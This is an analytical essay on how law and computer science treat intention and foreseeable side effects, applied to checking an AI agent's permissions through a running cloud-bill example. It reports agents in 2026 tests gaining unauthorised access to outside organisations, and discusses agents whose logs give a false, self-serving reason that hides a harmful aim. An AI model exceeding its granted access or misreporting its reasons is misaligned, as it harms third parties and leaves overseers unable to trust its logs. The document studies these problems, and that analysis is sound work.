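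In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected a stated reason without deciding what the real one was. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, and said that the Justice Department had requested it to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. But the record, which grew by more than 12,000 pages during the litigation, showed that Ross had wanted the question since his first weeks in office. His staff had asked one department after another to request it before the Justice Department agreed.

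Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a five-justice majority on this point, concluded that the Voting Rights Act explanation "seems to have been contrived". He had already found that the evidence before Ross could reasonably support adding the question, and that an official may have unstated reasons as well as a stated one. But the law requires agencies to explain themselves so that courts and the public can examine their reasons, and an invented explanation defeats that purpose. The Court sent the decision back to the department, and the government soon dropped the question.

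A permission check could use the same remedy, refusing the shutdown in case C and requiring a true explanation if the log turns out to be false. But somebody first has to discover the falsehood. The states that challenged Ross had lawyers, emails and months of litigation, and even then four justices thought the Court should not have looked beyond the stated reason.

The Court also considered foreseeable effects when it decided whether the challengers could sue over an undercount. The government argued that they couldn't, because any undercount would come from households that broke the law by not replying. The Court answered that the challengers could rely on the question's "predictable effect" on other people's decisions. The same reasoning could apply to a check on an agent that leaves a password where another agent will probably use it.

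### Declared purposes under the GDPR

Courts examine the reasons for a decision after it is made, with evidence that a regulator won't have beforehand. A regulator can instead hold people to the purpose they declare. Under Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not then process it in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. A gym that collects phone numbers to tell members about changes to classes can't later pass them to an insurer just because the insurer would find them useful. The regulator can compare the new use with the declared purpose without deciding whether the gym was sincere when it collected the numbers.

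This principle, called purpose limitation, also requires organisations to forecast effects. Unless the person has consented or a law allows the new use, Article 6(4) requires the organisation to decide whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one by considering how the two are connected, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences for the people concerned, and any safeguards such as encryption.

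A Hungarian case shows how the principle applies to testing. After a technical fault in 2018, the internet provider Digi copied customers' data into a test database to find and correct errors. It forgot to delete the copy, and in 2019 an ethical hacker got into it and told the company. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that testing and correcting errors could be compatible with the original purpose of serving those customers. But it also held that Digi could not keep the copy for longer than the testing required, so Digi was liable for keeping it even though its aim had been innocent throughout.

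A declared purpose can limit conduct only if it is specific. In 2013 the EU's national data protection authorities warned that phrases such as "improving users' experience" would usually be too vague. An agent's request for access to "help with the project" is also too vague. Purpose limitation also doesn't prevent harm that falls within the declared purpose. If the agent may shut down the other team's machines to save money, case A complies with the declaration even at a 30% risk. Some permission systems for agents work similarly and share both weaknesses.

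### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, considers both an AI system's declared purpose and how people are likely to depart from it. Article 3 defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use intended by its provider (the company that develops the system or markets it as its own), as specified in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Because the definition covers all these materials, it is harder for providers to state their aims selectively. A company that rules out recruitment in its manual but advertises the product to recruiters has specified recruitment as a purpose.

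The same article defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". Those systems include other AI systems, so a provider may have to consider how its agent interacts with other providers' agents. Misuse in this sense doesn't require a bad motive, so a tired clerk who relies on a tool for a decision that its manual excludes is misusing it.

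A system's intended purpose mostly determines whether the strict rules for high-risk systems apply. If they do, the provider's duties also cover foreseeable misuse. Article 9 requires the provider to assess the risks of both the intended use and the misuse, Article 13 requires instructions that warn of those risks, and Article 14 requires human oversight designed to reduce them. A tool for cutting cloud bills would probably not count as high-risk, so its provider could escape these duties even if the tool could easily damage other people's work.

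The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply mainly from August 2026. Some organisations that use high-risk systems will also have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights, a related duty that now applies from 2 December 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

| Provision | What it goes by | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3, definitions | Intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse | 2 February 2025 |
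| Article 5(1)(a), ban on harmful manipulation | The "objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 6 and Annex III, list of high-risk uses | Intended purpose | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 9, 13 and 14, duties for high-risk systems | Intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery |
| Article 55, duties for the most capable general-purpose models | Systemic risks, including reasonably foreseeable harm | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

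*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) objects that the Act's treatment of intention is circular, because if an outcome is foreseeable, the developer can be said to intend it. The objection has some force, since a law that defines intention by foreseeability in effect tests only for foreseeability, and would be clearer if it said so. The Act's ban on manipulation comes closer to saying so. It applies to techniques that have either the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, and the Act's preamble explains that nobody needs to have intended the harm.

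### Agents that left their test environments

The first dispute over the Act's reach concerns unreleased agents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reported that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a similar case at Google, where a Gemini model accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, using credentials that it believed were within the test's scope. On that account, the model was trying to do its assigned task, so a check on its aim would have found nothing wrong, even though the companies had not authorised the access.

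The European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), relayed in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Uuk reports that in November the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices.

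*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on people familiar with the matter, that formal investigations of the two companies may follow as early as December 2026, or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing their replies, and it has not found that either company broke the law. If it does, it can fine that company up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

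The companies' best defence may be an exemption in Article 2 for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also quotes him as saying it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape from a test as putting an agent into service. On this argument, whether the Act applies depends on what the developer was doing, which in this case was running a test.

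An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a different answer, in which the Act's reach depends on a model's effects. The official said the Commission won't enforce the Act against testing as such but can enforce it if a model escapes and affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The exemption covers activity "prior to" a model's release, which favours the companies if the models were unreleased but wouldn't help with tests of a model already on sale. It excludes "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a planned exercise, outside a laboratory, to gather data on how a system performs its intended purpose. An agent's accidental escape into a stranger's network doesn't fit that definition, though the phrase alone might seem to cover it. Oddly, a developer that deliberately tested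 its system on the public would get less protection than one whose agent reached the public by mistake.

The Commission has a more promising argument under Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The Commission told Soares that these duties run from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The issue would then be the company's own precautions, and nobody would have to decide whether an escaped agent had entered the market. A court would still have to reconcile this argument with the exemption.

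Under a rule based only on actual effects, researchers couldn't know whether the Act covered a test until they saw how it turned out. A rule based on foreseeable effects avoids this problem, because a developer can ask beforehand whether a competent observer would expect the agent to be able to reach outside systems. The exemption would then protect a properly isolated experiment even if a freak accident occurred, but not a careless experiment that happened to end well.

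Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will. Soares reports that Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, asks whether it should be enough for an AI company to say "I didn't want this to happen", or whether the authorities should examine what it did to prevent it. Accepting the company's statement would excuse nearly every accident, because an unwanted escape is never an aim. Examining the precautions is harder because, according to an open letter that Uuk summarises, the most demanding duties in the Act rest on what providers declare about themselves.

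### Ayres and Balkin on agents without intentions

Accidents of this kind also pose a problem for American law because many of its rules require someone to have had a particular state of mind. A nonprofit has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach under California's computer crime law, much of which applies to people who "knowingly" access a system without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. If no employee knew about the access when it happened, the claim may depend on whether an agent can know something, or whether its maker must be held liable as though it had known.

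In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that if AI programs have no intentions, a company might escape liability for a wrong that requires intention by having a program do what an employee would otherwise have done. They propose two remedies from existing law. First, where a rule requires intention, courts should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Second, where a human would be liable only for purpose, knowledge or recklessness, the people who design, maintain and deploy the program should be liable if they fail to take reasonable care. Under both remedies, liability falls on people or companies rather than on the program.

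Ayres and Balkin expect the objection that the law protects human defendants from such strict standards. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required prosecutors in a case about online threats to show that the speaker had some awareness of how others would take his words. Otherwise, people might keep quiet for fear of being misunderstood. Ayres and Balkin answer that these protections serve human liberty, and a program has no liberty to lose and can't be frightened into silence. Their argument doesn't depend on their premise that AI lacks intentions. Even if an agent had real aims, it wouldn't follow that the law should give it the same benefit of the doubt as a person facing prison.

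Ayres and Balkin's main example is defamation. A public figure who sues an American newspaper must prove that it knew a story was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. They think it makes little sense to ask what a language model knew when it accuses somebody of invented crimes. They compare the model to a badly designed product, and argue that its makers should have to choose training material carefully, test the model and add reasonable filters. A person who prompts a model in order to produce a defamatory story and then publishes it is still subject to the ordinary rules, because that person has intentions.

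Reasonable care gives the same result in all three versions of the cloud bill. American judges sometimes measure it with Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, under which a person is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. Suppose a message to the other team costs $100 in delay and would reliably reveal whether the job is running. At a 5% risk, the message would prevent an expected loss of $2,500, so the company is careless if its agent doesn't send it, whatever the agent's aim. The formula doesn't require the longer wait considered earlier under Walzer's condition, because that wait would cost more than the expected loss it would prevent.

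The first remedy seems weaker than the second. Ayres and Balkin cite a rule in the American law of torts (civil wrongs) that treats people as intending results they know are substantially certain. Their own presumption covers anything foreseeable, a much lower threshold that is close to the one Parliament rejected for English murder trials in 1967. The presumption could also erase distinctions that the law makes on purpose. If a hiring program intends every foreseeable effect of its choices, then any foreseeable disparate impact becomes disparate treatment, and *Feeney*'s line between "because of" and "in spite of" disappears for employers who use AI. Some people would welcome that, but it is a large change to make through a presumption, and the second remedy reaches most of the same harms without it.

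Holding the people who design and deploy AI to reasonable care also has a drawback, because fear of liability could lead them to withhold useful tools or block lawful speech. Ayres and Balkin address this concern only in part, by asking for reasonable filters rather than perfect ones.

### Replies and later proposals

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, criticise Ayres and Balkin for denying that AI programs have intentions. They argue that legal intent has never described anyone's inner life, since courts convict companies, which have no minds, and enforce contracts that one party privately meant as a joke. They consider it more useful to ask when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a given purpose, and suggest five factors: how far the system acts on its own initiative, whether it keeps pursuing a goal past obstacles, whether its design leads people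 to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting is. In fifty trials where they introduced one failure after another, no agent drifted from its assigned goal, even when it gave up on carrying it out.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Ayres and Balkin also let courts ascribe intentions to programs, and Gervais and Nay also hold humans responsible for what programs do. Only the first two of the five factors have much to do with aims. The other three concern trust, evidence and danger, and would be good reasons to impose liability even on a system with no aims.

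Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a test of how far a system behaves as if it has intentions, so that supervision can increase accordingly. The test scores purpose, foresight, volition, persistence over time and coherence from 0 to 4 and takes the average. This average can hide the score that matters most for a permission. An agent that scores 4, 0, 4, 4 and 3 has the same average, 3.0, as one that scores 2, 4, 3, 3 and 3, but the first pursues its goal hard while foreseeing nothing. They partly address this by suggesting separate limits for separate scores, such as shorter tasks for a persistent system with little foresight. They haven't yet validated the test, and they acknowledge that a system might behave differently when it is being measured.

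Other scholars use an agent's apparent aims as evidence about people. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system creates further agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful instruction, the developer supplied a general tool, and nobody can sue the agents. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts treat the system's goal-directedness as a stand-in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for care, then trace each to whoever shaped it. This approach makes sense after a loss, when a court has to divide responsibility among several companies, but it is less useful for a permission check.

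In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2025) object to treating software like a human agent. They use the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, as a list of harms to prevent, such as an agent's exceeding its authority or serving someone else's interests. The interfaces between programs can prevent many of these harms, because a shop's software can refuse an order that falls outside its rules. A limit on a human employee's authority has little effect unless the employee fears dismissal, whereas an AI agent with no access to the other team's machines can't shut them down in case A, B or C.

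When an agent does have access, courts and companies will still want to know why it acted, and they will often have only its log. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that missing, selective or self-serving logs should count as evidence of defective design and can justify an inference against whoever controlled the logging. Under *McDonnell Douglas*, by contrast, an employer need only produce a reason, and the worker must then show that it is false. If that burden shifted to the company in case C, the company would have a motive to build records that the agent can't slant, such as an automatic list of every machine the agent looked at before choosing.

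## Formal definitions of intention and side effects for AI agents

An agent's log is not reliable evidence of its aim, so a permission check would benefit from a definition of intention that doesn't depend on what the agent says. Computer scientists have proposed several such definitions, most of which use causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the others. In a model of the cloud bill, the variables would include the agent's decision, the size of the bill, and whether the other team's job stops. Some variables are random as far as the agent knows, such as which machine the job is on. An engineer can intervene in the model by setting a variable to a chosen value and ignoring its rule, for example to work out what would happen if the job stopped even though the machines stayed on.

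### Guaranteeing an outcome

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define an aim by what an agent would do if the result were going to happen anyway. In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay regardless, but he would still start the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

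The full definition covers agents that act for several reasons at once or under uncertainty. An agent follows a policy, π, which is a rule for choosing an action from what it observes. A setting, e, specifies everything random in the model. With policy π, the agent intentionally causes the outcomes of a set of variables O in setting e if three conditions hold:

1. There is a set of variables Y that contains all of O. Each variable in Y has its own set of settings, and e is in the set for every variable in O.
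2. The agent could have followed some other policy, π̂, for which E[ΣU | π] ≤ E[ΣU | π̂, Y fixed by π in W].
3. Y and its sets of settings are minimal, meaning that no smaller selection from them would satisfy condition 2.

U is the set of quantities the agent cares about, ΣU is their total, and E is the expected value given the agent's own beliefs. W contains all the sets of settings from condition 1. The left side of the inequality is the total the agent expects from its actual policy, π. The right side is the total it would expect from the other policy if, in the settings in W, the variables in Y still took the values π would have given them. If the right side is at least as large, those values were the agent's reason for choosing π. Condition 3 keeps out side effects, since Y could otherwise include any result.

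In case A of the cloud bill, suppose the agent cares only about the saving, which is worth 4 units to it. Shutting the machines down is then worth 4, and leaving them on is worth 0. If the saving were guaranteed, leaving them on would also be worth 4, so the agent intends the saving. If the job were guaranteed to stop instead, leaving them on would still be worth 0, so the agent doesn't intend to stop the job. The result is the same whether the risk of stopping the job is 30% or 99%.

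In case B, suppose the agent cares only about the computing capacity, which is worth 100 units if the job stops. Shutting the machines down has a 5% chance of stopping the job, so it is worth 5 units. If the job were going to stop in that 5% of settings anyway, leaving the machines on would also be worth 5. The agent therefore intends both to stop the job and to free the capacity. Guaranteeing the lower bill would not change its choice, so the saving is a side effect, even if it is recorded in the agent's log as the only reason, as in case C.

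Strictly, the agent in case B intentionally stops the job only in settings where there is a job to stop. Because the setting can't be known in advance, a permission check would have to test whether the agent would intentionally stop the job in at least one setting it considers possible.

### Testing behaviour instead of beliefs

This definition requires knowing the agent's beliefs and preferences, which aren't specified for a language model. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, which replaces the inequality with a test of whether the agent's policy changes when an outcome is fixed in advance. If it does, the agent intended that outcome. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent chooses the best policy under every possible intervention and departs from its alternative only for a strictly higher payoff. The method resembles Bratman's planning test, except that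 an experimenter deliberately changes the circumstances. An engineer could simulate case C with the job already stopped and see whether the agent still shuts down the machines.

Ward and colleagues first applied the behavioural version to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. During one agent's training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it directly in front of the agent, the agent carried on to the end, so it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course. Checking every minimal set of outcomes was infeasible, so these results show only whether the coin was enough of a reason by itself.

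They also tried the method on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. A user who feared they were having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was coming, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues took the change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to seek help. In another test, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It gave hints about yellow fruit and stopped once the user said "banana", but kept hinting if the user said "apple".

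In a third test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition gives the awkward result that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have made it put more weight on avoiding harm.

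The sentence meant to fix an outcome also gave the model new information, and the same could happen with the cloud bill. An agent that learns somebody has already stopped the job might leave the machines alone because it suspects a fault, even if it never wanted the job stopped. An experimenter would need to vary the message and its source before drawing a conclusion. The GPT-4 tests were illustrative conversations, so they don't provide an error rate that a permission check could use.

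Later work partly replaces the yes-or-no question with one of degree. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores how well assuming that a system pursues a given goal predicts its behaviour. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the models it tested didn't fully use their abilities towards the goals they had been given. This is a problem for the behavioural definition, because its proof assumes an agent that always chooses the best policy. Newer models may come closer to this, but an agent may still fail to adapt simply because it is bad at adapting.

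### Choosing the alternatives and the variables

Ward and colleagues based their definition on the one in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). Both definitions involve fixing some variables and checking whether an alternative action becomes at least as good. The 2018 definition also requires an intended outcome to be the best one the agent thinks possible. Ward and colleagues object that the agent may be unable to influence that outcome. Their example is a video recommender that earns most when a user falls asleep with the app running. Under the 2018 definition, the only kind of "watching" the recommender intends is the user falling asleep, which it can't bring about.

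Both definitions need a reference set, which is a list of alternatives to compare with what the agent did. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but he intends only to impress his girlfriend if the alternative is another job with the same pay that would please his parents.

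The choice of reference set can hide a harmful aim. In a mixed version of the cloud bill, the agent gains 4 units from the saving and an expected 1 unit from the chance of stopping the job, and spends 2 units of effort on the shutdown, for a total of 3. If the only alternative is doing nothing, guaranteeing the saving makes doing nothing worth 4, which is better than 3, so under the 2018 definition the agent intends only the saving. If the alternative is shutting down an equally idle group that can't contain the job, that is worth 2, and guaranteeing the stopped job raises it to 3, so the agent intends to stop the job. A check for hidden aims should therefore include an alternative that achieves the stated aim without the harm.

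What counts as intended also depends on the choice of variables. In Thomson's loop case, the side track rejoins the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits a man on the loop. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find that if the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, a person who diverts the trolley intends the hit but not the death. If a single variable covers both, the person intends the death. This is the problem of closeness again. The definition gives a definite answer for each model, but someone has to decide whether to model stopping a job and losing its work as one event or two.

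### Near-certain side effects

These definitions never count a foreseen side effect as intended, however certain it is. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) starts from criminal law and adds a separate category for oblique intent. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if it believes the effect is almost certain to follow from its action, or almost certain to follow if its intended result happens.

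The second possibility covers plans that will probably fail. A companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021), considers a plane owner who plants a bomb on board to collect the insurance. The bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, so the passengers will probably live. But if his plan works, they will certainly die, so he obliquely intends their deaths. The equivalent for an AI agent might be guessing a password when the guess is probably wrong but would lock out the account's owner if it were right.

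Ashton writes the test as a probability above a threshold C between 0 and 1. Applying it to the first possibility requires no knowledge of the agent's preferences, so it is much easier to use than the definitions of direct intention. But it still depends on the agent's own estimates, and a threshold close to 1 would miss both risks in case A, as the English test of virtual certainty does.

A lower threshold would catch more risks, but Ashton points out that no single threshold suits every harm. A 0.5% chance of breaking a window is very different from a 0.5% chance of killing someone. To prevent reckless behaviour, a programmer would also need to rank outcomes by how serious they are.

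Ashton's definition of direct intent is less successful. It requires that the agent had a choice, could observe the result, foresaw that its action might cause it, and aimed at it. But Ashton treats the last condition as met if the agent had an alternative less likely to cause the result. Read literally, this means the agent in case A directly intends to stop the job, since leaving the machines on would have been less likely to stop it. Ashton defends the rule by saying it reflects how courts infer aims from conduct. However, courts treat such conduct as evidence, which they can weigh against other evidence. Ashton makes it part of the definition, so almost any foreseen and avoidable risk counts as an aim.

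### Double effect in formal logic

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, put the doctrine's four conditions into a form that a computer can check. In their version, the first condition rules out forbidden actions, and the total benefit must exceed the harm by more than a set amount. They describe a further condition, that the agent would rather not be in the situation, but leave it out because it requires difficult counterfactual reasoning.

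To decide whether a harm is a means, their method deletes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the harm. If the program can then no longer prove that the good effect will happen, the harm counts as a means. They tested this on the switch and push versions of the trolley case, with two people on the main track instead of five. Turning the switch passed and the push failed. Checking the condition on means took less than half a second in each case.

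The program deduced the agent's intention to save the two people from an obligation to save them, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had supplied. They also wrote the 38 or 39 statements describing each scene, gave each death a value of −1, and set the required margin of benefit at 0.5. Their logic had no way to handle uncertainty, so it couldn't distinguish a 5% risk from a 30% risk.

The deletion test can also go wrong when a harm and a benefit involve the same object, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge. In case A, if the program describes the harm as "the job on machine 7 stops", it will delete all its information about machine 7. It then can't prove that switching off machine 7 saves money, so it wrongly classifies stopping the job as a means to the saving. Describing the harm without mentioning the machine avoids the mistake.

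A rigid ban on harmful means can be dangerous. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics*, describe a smart home program that applied double effect during a fire at night. The designers gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because they use electricity. People needed the lights to find their way out, so the program classed the lights as a harmful means to a good end and did not evacuate the house. The designers couldn't agree on a remedy. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the electricity use as a consequence of the lights being on, which would make it a side effect rather than a means. They conclude that developers should test such systems on specific scenarios, as well as having the written values approved.

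Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that the main obstacle to using their method more widely is the need to inspect a system's intentions. They imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both choose the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs. The cars have the same options and the same scale of values, so double effect can distinguish them only by their intentions. If a system reveals nothing about its inner workings, a checker can ask what it intends, but has to trust that the answer is honest.

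### Inferring intentions from choices

People usually solve this problem with one another without direct access to anyone's thoughts. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) models how they do this. The model starts with sets of desires a person might have, computes what someone with each set would choose, and keeps the sets that match the person's actual choice. It then uses a definition like those above to identify which results the person intended.

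They tested it on 100 people recruited online, who read about a man named Hank diverting a trolley. The number of people on each track varied across 11 versions of the story, and in some versions one of them was Hank's brother. Participants judged whether the action was permissible, whether Hank acted in order to kill those on the side track, whether he acted in order to save those on the main track, and whether he valued all lives equally or only those of loved ones.

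In every case, participants were more likely to think that Hank meant to save people than that he meant to kill them. They most often thought he meant to kill when the diversion saved no more people than it killed, or when his brother was on the side track. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the average answers when it used five adjustable parameters, and 0.95 when it used three. To match the judgements of permissibility, the model weighted intention at 0.8 and the number of lives at 0.2.

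That fit is impressive, but it covers only 11 versions of one story, and it is a fit to people's opinions. Hank is fictional and has no real aim for participants to identify, so the experiment provides no evidence that people infer aims accurately.

By the same reasoning, an inference about an AI agent's aim depends heavily on the starting guess. In the earlier version of case C with twenty idle groups, three might contain the other team's job. Suppose the check starts with a 1% suspicion that the agent is after the job, and a hostile agent would always choose from those three. If the agent shuts down only one group, and it is one of the three, the probability of a hostile aim rises only to about 6%, because a harmless agent would choose one of them 15% of the time. If it shuts down exactly those three, the probability rises to about 92%. But if the initial suspicion was 1 in 10,000, the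 same pattern raises it only to about 10%. Somebody has to choose the initial figure, and there may be little data to base it on.

### Penalties for side effects

Other methods, such as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blame, leave aims out entirely. Their measure starts with how much an action raises the probability of a bad outcome compared with an alternative, then lowers that amount if the alternative would have been burdensome. The calculation can use the probabilities a person should have known, such as the risks listed in drug warnings that a doctor didn't read, so it can cover foreseeable effects as well as foreseen ones. It doesn't include how bad the outcome is, so a permission check would need to add that.

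Researchers have also tried to make agents avoid side effects by subtracting a penalty from their reward during training. *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. Breaking a vase incurs a large penalty because the agent can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole. The penalty for moving the vase is small, since the agent can move it back.

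Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, look at how an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. Leaving out a scaling factor, their adjusted reward is:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s. Qᵢ measures how well the agent could then pursue another goal, i, and ∅ means doing nothing. The sum covers the changes across all the other goals, and λ sets their weight.

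In the cloud bill example, suppose the shutdown earns a reward of 4 and λ is 1.5. The other goals are delivering the results of the other team's job and running a large calculation on the idle machines. Each has a value of 10 if the agent does nothing. With a 5% risk to the other team's job, the shutdown lowers the first value to 9.5. It lowers the second to 9, because somebody would have to restart the machines. The changes total 1.5, so the penalty is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 and the adjusted reward is 1.75, which means the shutdown is still worthwhile. With a 30% risk, the first value falls to 7 and the second is still 9. The penalty is then 1.5 × 4 = 6 and the adjusted reward is −2, so the agent should leave the machines on.

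Cases A, B and C all get the same result because the formula doesn't refer to reasons. It measures what the agent could still achieve, not what other people lose. If nobody had included the other team's results among the goals, the agent might have received no penalty for putting the job at risk. Turner and colleagues found that even randomly generated goals could prevent damage in small simulated worlds, but far more could go wrong in a company's computer systems. Unlike relative reachability, which counts only losses, the formula also penalises gains, which discourages an agent from acquiring more power than it needs.

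Every such penalty needs a baseline, a state of affairs to compare against. If the baseline is the world as it was when the agent started, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that other people make. If the other team decided to delete its own old files, the agent might try to stop the deletion.

Comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted causes a different problem. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a vase that will fall off a conveyor belt and break unless the agent removes it. The agent earns its reward by rescuing the vase, then puts it back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted.

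The formula above avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the agent has rescued the vase, putting it back counts as a new harm. But under this baseline, an agent may not be penalized for failing to repair its mistakes. If it has started a script that will shut down the wrong machines in an hour, the outcome of doing nothing now includes that shutdown, so letting it happen adds no further penalty. The agent would have been penalized for starting the script only if it had foreseen the problem at the time.

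### What each approach needs to know

| Approach | About the agent | About the world | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention from preferences | Its beliefs and everything it values | Only what the agent believes | Variables and alternatives |
| Intention from behaviour | How it acts when outcomes are fixed | A model that matches the agent's own | Variables and interventions |
| Near-certain side effects | Its estimates of probability, and sometimes its aim | Only what the agent believes | Threshold |
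| Double effect in logic | Its intentions | Causes and effects | Values, prohibitions and required margin |
| Inference from choices | What it chose | What else it could have chosen | Initial probabilities |
| Penalty for side effects | What it could still achieve afterwards | A forecast of effects | Baseline, other goals and λ |

Effects-based methods still require someone to judge which losses matter and how much, and a bad forecast will produce a bad decision. But the company can ask the other team what its job is worth and check whether the job is running. Learning what an agent values requires either inspecting a system that nobody fully understands or running repeated experiments on it, and there is little time for either during a permission check. An engineer could run those experiments before deploying the agent and use the results to decide how much access to give it.

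Almost none of these methods take the owner's consent into account. The exception is the first condition in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's version of double effect, which rules out forbidden actions. A company could use it to forbid shutting down another team's machines without that team's consent, and a program could check that rule without estimating the agent's aim or the harm.

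## Experiments on whether inferred and stated aims are reliable

Anyone checking an agent's aim has to infer it from what the agent does or rely on what the agent says. Psychologists have long studied how reliable both methods are when people use them on one another, and since 2023 researchers have run similar experiments on language models.

### How people judge one another's intentions

*Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, reports an experiment with 78 people in a Manhattan park. Some read a story in which a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care about the environment and just wants as much profit as he can get. The programme goes ahead and the harm occurs. Of these readers, 82% said the chairman harmed the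 environment intentionally. Others read a version in which the programme helps the environment, and only 23% of them said he helped it intentionally.

In both stories, the change to the environment is a side effect, and the chairman cares equally little about it. If people used "intentionally" only to report what someone was aiming at, they should have given similar answers to both.

The finding has held up well in large samples. In *Many Labs 2* (2018), Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with nearly 8,000 people, who rated on a seven-point scale how intentional the result was. The ratings averaged 5.34 for the harm and 2.17 for the help. But Robbins, Shepard and Rochat (2017) tested eight cultures and found that the pattern was weaker in some and reversed in rural communities in Samoa and Vanuatu, so it may not be a fixed feature of human thought.

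Knobe's own explanation is that moral judgement is part of the ordinary concept of intentional action. Others think people want to blame the chairman and choose the word that lets them do so. Guglielmo and Malle (2010) found that people rarely called the harm intentional when they could choose from several descriptions, including that the chairman "knowingly" harmed the environment. Edouard Machery suggested that people count a side effect as intentional when they see it as a cost the person accepted for a benefit. In his example, a man wants the largest smoothie in the shop. Most people say he intentionally pays an extra dollar for it, but far fewer say he intentionally gets the free commemorative cup that comes with it.

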